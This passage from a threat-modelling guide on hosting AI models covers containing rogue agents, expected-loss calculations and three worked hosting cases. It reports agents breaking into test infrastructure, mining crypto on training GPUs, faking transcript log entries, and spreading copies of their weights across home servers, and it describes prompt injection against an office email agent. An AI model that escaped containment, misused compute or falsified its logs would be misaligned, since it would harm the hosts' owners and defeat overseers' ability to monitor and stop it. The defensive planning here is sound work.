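| Rented cloud cluster | Yes, for about $22 an hour | A stolen account could pay for it, so spending and machine limits matter |
| Desktops and phones | Not on one device | Smaller models could run there, and a large one could use the device to reach other machines |

The copy would need at least 21 gaming GPUs with 24 GB each. An agent might try to run it across the exposed home servers described earlier, but it would be very slow. If passing data from one home to the next took 50 milliseconds, each token would take about a second, and a 1,000-token answer would take more than 17 minutes.

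A dedicated data centre is the most difficult case. Egress limits slow down a model leaving the facility, but they don't stop a copy from moving between servers inside it. The owner also has to control which programs can load the weights and check that each running copy has a known purpose.

Smaller models could spread much further. A 27-billion-weight model fits on one gaming GPU at 4 bits per weight, and models of that size have already copied themselves in tests. An agent trying to survive could put less capable copies of itself on many home computers, although those copies would be worse at breaking into other machines.

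### How much the incidents should worry an owner

There are good reasons not to read too much into these incidents. Most happened in hacking tests with the usual safeguards off, and the agents were trying to pass the test. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". About 95% of the agents in METR's investigation used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never intended to release.

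In later experiments, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the instructions and software from its public products. This is OpenAI's own preliminary result, but it suggests that an ordinary customer's agents are much safer than the ones in the test.

Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company running 1,000 agent jobs a day would have a break-in about every 24 days. If break-ins were a hundred times rarer in its jobs than in the hacking tests, it would have one about every six years.

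The evidence from May is more worrying because the agents weren't doing hacking tests. One was filling in a spreadsheet and tried to break through the package store when it couldn't open some linked files. Another left a message asking for a protein database. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they weren't meant to use, and that this became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

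The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reasonably argues that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry, but that the risk is no longer hypothetical. The owner of a host doesn't have to decide whether the agents had bad goals or bad instructions, because Hugging Face had to clean up the same servers either way, and both explanations call for much the same changes to the host.

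### Containing an agent

The first defence is a network that lets the agent reach only what it needs. Blocking its direct internet access isn't enough if it can reach another service that has access, as OpenAI learned. The owner should list every service the agent can reach, then everything those services can reach. Before a risky test, somebody should also try to connect to the internet from inside the sandbox. This takes a few minutes and would probably have revealed Anthropic's open connection.

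OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls around each sandbox and another around the whole cluster. The two sets should use different software, because a single flaw could otherwise defeat both. Giving each job its own package store would also make it harder for agents to find one another, but would require more storage and maintenance.

As with cloud accounts, credentials should be narrow and short-lived, ideally expiring when the job ends. An agent that just installs packages needs only read access to the store. Shared credentials are especially risky because they give every agent the same access. After a break-in, the owner has to replace the keys and rebuild the shared services, since the next agent may find whatever the last one left behind.

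Quotas on each job limit how much computing a rogue agent can use. A job limited to four H100s has 320 GB of GPU memory, too little for the 500 GB copy in the example. The scheduler should enforce the quota from outside the job and count all of a project's jobs together, so that an agent can't get around it by starting several small ones.

A quota wouldn't have prevented the mining in the ROME report, because the GPUs were already assigned to the training job. The owner can look for that kind of misuse by comparing a job's progress with the computing power it uses. If a tenth of the GPUs are mining, training should run roughly a tenth slower than expected.

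Logs should come from equipment the agent can't control. In Alibaba's case, the first warning came from the cloud firewall, while the training measurements showed nothing unusual. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained faked entries, which showed an agent running a different command from the one it had actually run. The fakes were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors rely on. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors use different records.

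Somebody also needs the authority to act on an alert. OpenAI's monitoring worked on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. OpenAI is now building tools that can stop every test of a given type at once. A smaller owner could adopt a rule of stopping the job first and investigating afterwards. Pausing a job on 100 H100s for a day over a false alert wastes about $6,600 of computing.

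## Choosing where to host a model, with three worked cases

An owner choosing a host can start with what each kind usually has to lose and to whom.

| Host | Most valuable asset | Likeliest attacker | Commonest way in | Strongest affordable defence | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared supercomputer | Research data and computing time | Criminals; curious users | A researcher's stolen login | Multi-factor login, repeated before sensitive storage | An intruder who gains root |
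| Dedicated AI data centre | Closed model weights | States, rivals and insiders | Staff credentials | Egress limits and very few people with access | Slow theft through ordinary answers; distillation |
| Rented cluster | Computing time and the cloud account | Criminals who resell access | Stolen keys and open control panels | Short-lived keys with quotas | The operator's staff; flaws in isolation |
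| Personal device | The owner's files and passwords | Automated scanners; senders of malicious messages | An open port or prompt injection | A closed port and a separate account | Instructions that the agent obeys |

Estimating how intruders would get in takes some judgement, because general surveys of break-ins don't count AI hosts separately. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which draws on a database of over 150,000 publicly known incidents, found that intruders used compromised accounts in 43% to 60% of cases over the past decade. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) instead ranks software flaws first, at 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. Companies probably call in Mandiant for their harder cases, so Cyentia's figure may be a better guide for an ordinary owner.

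### Published figures for chance and loss

The usual way to compare risks is:

Expected yearly loss = chance of an incident in a year × loss if it happens

The Cyentia Institute estimates that a typical organisation has a 9.3% chance of a significant incident in a year. The estimate is deliberately high because it covers only organisations already in the incident database.

The loss is harder to choose, because Cyentia's median is $603,000 and its mean is $14 million, which give expected yearly losses of $56,000 and $1.3 million. The mean is the right one for this formula, but a few enormous losses pull it up, and most victims lose far less. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives a mean of $4.99 million. All 602 organisations behind that mean had suffered a breach, according to IBM's *India Records its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach 2026* (2026), so the figure can't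 be used to estimate how often breaches happen.

### Case one: a closed model with a trillion weights

A developer needs 8,000 H100s to serve its model. Renting them at $2.74 an hour each costs $192 million a year. The other inputs are illustrative. Running its own data centre costs $200 million a year, including construction costs spread over several years, and theft of the weights would cost the developer $500 million.

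| | Rented capacity | Own data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, per year | $192 million | $200 million |
| Chance of theft, per year | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Expected yearly loss | $12.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Total | $204.5 million | $207.5 million |

Renting is better by $3 million if the chance of theft from the rented machines is 2.5%. If the chance is 3.5%, the developer's own data centre is better by $2 million. The calculation can't settle which host is better, because the answer changes at 3.1% and nobody can estimate the chance of theft that precisely. RAND's lowest score for an attack covers every probability up to 20%.

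The 1.5% chance for the developer's own building assumes that the developer has already taken the first three measures below, which together reduce the chance from 4%. The costs and effects are again illustrative, except for the figure that confidential computing requires about 21% more H100s for the same work.

| Defence | Yearly cost | Cut in the chance of theft | Loss avoided | Avoided per $1 |
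|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egress limit for the whole site | $0.5 million | 1 point | $5 million | $10 |
| Fewer people with access; two must approve | $1 million | 1 point | $5 million | $5 |
| Firmware checks and a separate management network | $1 million | 0.5 points | $2.5 million | $2.50 |
| Confidential computing | $42 million | 0.5 points | $2.5 million | $0.06 |

On these figures, the developer should adopt the first three measures and reject confidential computing. But a leading closed model needs SL4, which includes protecting the weights while the model runs.

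### Why expected loss fails for stolen weights

Expected loss works well for losses that happen often. A cloud company that has a hundred accounts stolen every year can predict next year's bill fairly well and charge customers enough to cover it. But in any given year, theft of its weights will cost the developer in case one either nothing or $500 million, never the expected $7.5 million. After the first theft, better security can't make the weights secret again.

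The estimated chance of theft is also close to a guess, because no thefts of leading models' weights have been publicly confirmed. Getting better data would mean waiting for several thefts to happen.

The $500 million leaves out harm to everyone else. Suppose criminals used the stolen model in attacks that did $20 billion of damage. Cutting the chance of theft by half a percentage point would then avoid $100 million a year, well above the $42 million cost of confidential computing. Confidential computing breaks even if a theft would cause $8.4 billion in losses.

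Detection won't limit the damage much either. Kutscher reports that the median espionage intrusion Mandiant investigated went unnoticed for 122 days. Open models take about as long, four months, to catch up with the best closed ones, so a rival could use up most of a stolen model's commercial value before the developer noticed the theft.

For this kind of loss, the developer should first decide which attackers it must stop, then find the cheapest host that can stop them. If it has to stop OC4 operations, it needs SL4. Ordinary rented capacity is then unsuitable, because the developer can't control who opens the servers or install its own device to limit outgoing traffic. It should use its own data centre or lease a whole building from a cloud provider that allows both. The developer can still use the ranking of defences to decide what to install first, but not to leave out anything SL4 requires.

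This will look expensive compared with ordinary security budgets. Companies spent an average of 10.9% of their IT budgets on security, according to IANS and Artico Search's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025). That share of a $200 million data centre would be about $22 million. Confidential computing alone costs nearly twice that in this case, though newer chips might reduce its cost to about $6 million. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports total security budgets of more than $30 million for companies with over $10 billion in revenue, so a smaller developer that budgets like its peers probably won't reach SL4.

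The developer accepts the risk of an OC5 operation. It also accepts that customers may distil the model and that a patient intruder could smuggle its weights out in the model's answers, because the developer can't remove either risk while selling access to the public.

### Case two: patient records on a national supercomputer

A university group wants to train an open-weight model further on hospital records. A national supercomputing centre has offered it 20,000 free GPU-hours. The group has to keep both the records and the new weights secret. If the centre bans sensitive data, as Bath did, the group has to go elsewhere, regardless of how the hosts otherwise compare.

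Estimates of a university's chance of a breach vary widely depending on what they count. In the education findings of the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026), 98% of 49 universities had identified a breach or attack in the past year. That figure is far too high for this purpose, because nearly all the affected colleges and universities reported phishing, which includes failed attempts. Cyentia puts the chance for educational institutions at 1.6 times the norm, which suggests about a 15% chance of a significant incident each year.

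Most incidents at a university wouldn't reach this project. If one in five did, the chance would be 3%. For the loss, the group could use the healthcare average of $6.64 million in *2026 CODB Industry Deck Healthcare* (2026), a set of IBM slides. That is probably too high for a single research project, but it errs on the side of caution:

0.03 × $6.64 million ≈ $200,000 a year

The government survey is more useful for deciding which attackers to consider. Among colleges and universities that had identified a breach or attack, 29% reported unauthorised access to files or networks by staff, 23% by students and 17% by outsiders. The group should therefore plan for colleagues who look at files they shouldn't, as well as criminals with stolen logins.

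The costs and effects of the defences are illustrative, and each row assumes that the group takes only that measure.

| Defence | Cost | Effect | Loss avoided | Avoided per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the records after three months instead of a year | $2,000 | Three-quarters less time at risk | $150,000 | $75 |
| Remove names and other identifiers before uploading | $10,000 | Loss 60% smaller | $120,000 | $12 |
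| Separate storage behind a second login | $15,000 | Chance halved | $100,000 | $7 |
| Whole nodes that no other user shares | $5,500 | Chance 5% lower | $10,000 | $2 |

Together, the first three measures reduce the expected loss to $10,000 by cutting the time to 25%, the loss to 40% and the chance to 50% of their original values. Reserving whole nodes would then cost $5,500 and reduce the expected loss by only $500, so the group can do without it unless the hospital requires it.

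Deletion comes first because it takes little effort and works even if nobody notices an attack. Healthcare organisations in IBM's study took an average of 220 days to identify a breach. By then, the records would have been gone from the supercomputer for about four months.

The group could instead rent a cluster that the hospital has approved for patient data. Suppose this would halve the remaining $10,000 loss. At Amazon's price of $5.97 per GPU-hour, 20,000 hours would cost $119,400, far more than the $5,000 reduction in risk is worth. But if the group trains only a small set of added weights with LoRA, it may need just 500 hours, which would cost about $3,000. Renting is the better choice up to about 840 hours, above which it makes more sense to put the patient records on the free shared machine.

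By using the supercomputer, the group accepts the risk that an intruder who gains root access during the three months could copy the records. Deleting the records doesn't remove what the model has learned from them, so the group should protect the new weights as carefully as the records.

### Case three: an agent on a small firm's desktop

An accounting firm with 20 employees runs a 30-billion-parameter open model on a desktop with a 24 GB GPU. The model powers an agent that reads 200 emails and documents each working day, searches client files and sends replies. Renting an H100 for a year would cost $24,000, and the agent would still receive the same malicious emails, so the firm keeps the model on the desktop.

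In the business findings of the same UK survey, DSIT and the Home Office found that 24% of small businesses had been victims of cyber crime in the past year, but only 3% of businesses of all sizes had suffered a crime other than phishing. Estimates of what an attack costs a small firm vary widely. In the survey, the median cost of a business's most disruptive breach or attack was £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. Cyentia's median for firms with revenue under $100 million is $357,000.

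Both could be right, because the survey covers every incident a firm noticed and was willing to report, while Cyentia's losses come from incidents serious enough to leave a public record. Very large losses are rare among smaller companies. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) found that 0.7% of insurance claims from companies with revenue under $2 billion reached $5 million, compared with 24% of claims from larger companies.

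None of these figures covers attacks on AI agents alone, so the firm has to use illustrative numbers. At the rates in the earlier prompt injection example, an agent that reads 50,000 items a year has about a 22% chance of being successfully attacked. If a successful attack costs $40,000, the expected loss is $8,800 a year.

The defences below also cover two smaller risks. The first is a 10% chance that someone has left the model's port open, which would give a stranger a 20% chance of doing the same $40,000 of damage. The second is a 1% chance that a burglar takes the computer and its files.

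| Defence | Yearly cost | Loss avoided | Avoided per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check from outside that the port is closed | $50 | $800 | $16 |
| Separate account holding only the files the agent needs | $500 | $7,700 | $15 |
| Disk encryption and a screen lock | $50 | $400 | $8 |
| An employee approves every outgoing message | $1,700 | $7,900 | $5 |

The separate account limits the damage from prompt injection to $5,000. Having an employee approve messages would stop nine attacks in ten, but once the separate account is in place, this would save only about $990 a year and cost $1,700 of the employee's time. The firm should take the first three measures, which cost $600, and accept that a malicious email may occasionally cause the agent to leak whatever is in its folder.

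Now suppose the firm lets the agent pay invoices, so that an attack could cost $20,000 even with the separate account. Approval would save nearly $4,000 a year and is worth paying for. Only the agent's permissions have changed, not the computer, the model or the attackers, so the firm should redo the calculation before it gives the agent new powers.

### Checking that a threat model is finished

A threat model is finished when every asset has a named attacker, every defence has a test, every alarm has a person who responds, and the whole document has a review date. For the main risk in each case, that might look like this:

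| Check | Developer | University group | Accounting firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset and attacker | Weights; a foreign intelligence service | Patient records; somebody with a stolen or misused login | Client files; the sender of a malicious email |
| Test of a defence | Outside experts try to smuggle out a terabyte of dummy data | A colleague without permission tries to open the records | The owner emails the agent an instruction to forward a dummy file |
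| Who responds to an alarm | An engineer on call who may cut off outgoing traffic | The centre's security staff, who phone a named researcher | The owner, who can switch the agent off |
| Review date | Before each new model goes into service | The day the records are due for deletion | Every year, and before the agent gets new permissions |

The first row needs a more specific answer than "hackers", because a defence that stops an amateur may not slow down a spy. If the owner can't think of anyone who would want an asset, either it needs no special protection or the owner has misjudged its value.

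Tests should cover the defence as it runs in practice. For example, the group should check that deleting the records also deletes any copies in backups. The accounting firm should repeat its email test after changing the model, since a new model may follow instructions that the old one ignored.

Owners should also treat warnings from outsiders as alarms, since victims found the first evidence themselves in just 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. An owner needs a public contact address that someone monitors, and that person needs logs that go back far enough to investigate. Kutscher describes intruders who stayed for nearly 400 days at organisations that typically kept logs for only 90, which left no record of how they got in. If nobody can respond at night, the alarm should stop the job automatically, or the owner should assume in the estimates that an intruder has until morning.

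Someone should have the review date in their calendar, because a rise in GPU rental prices or a newly published vulnerability can make a host a more attractive target even if nothing on the machine has changed.
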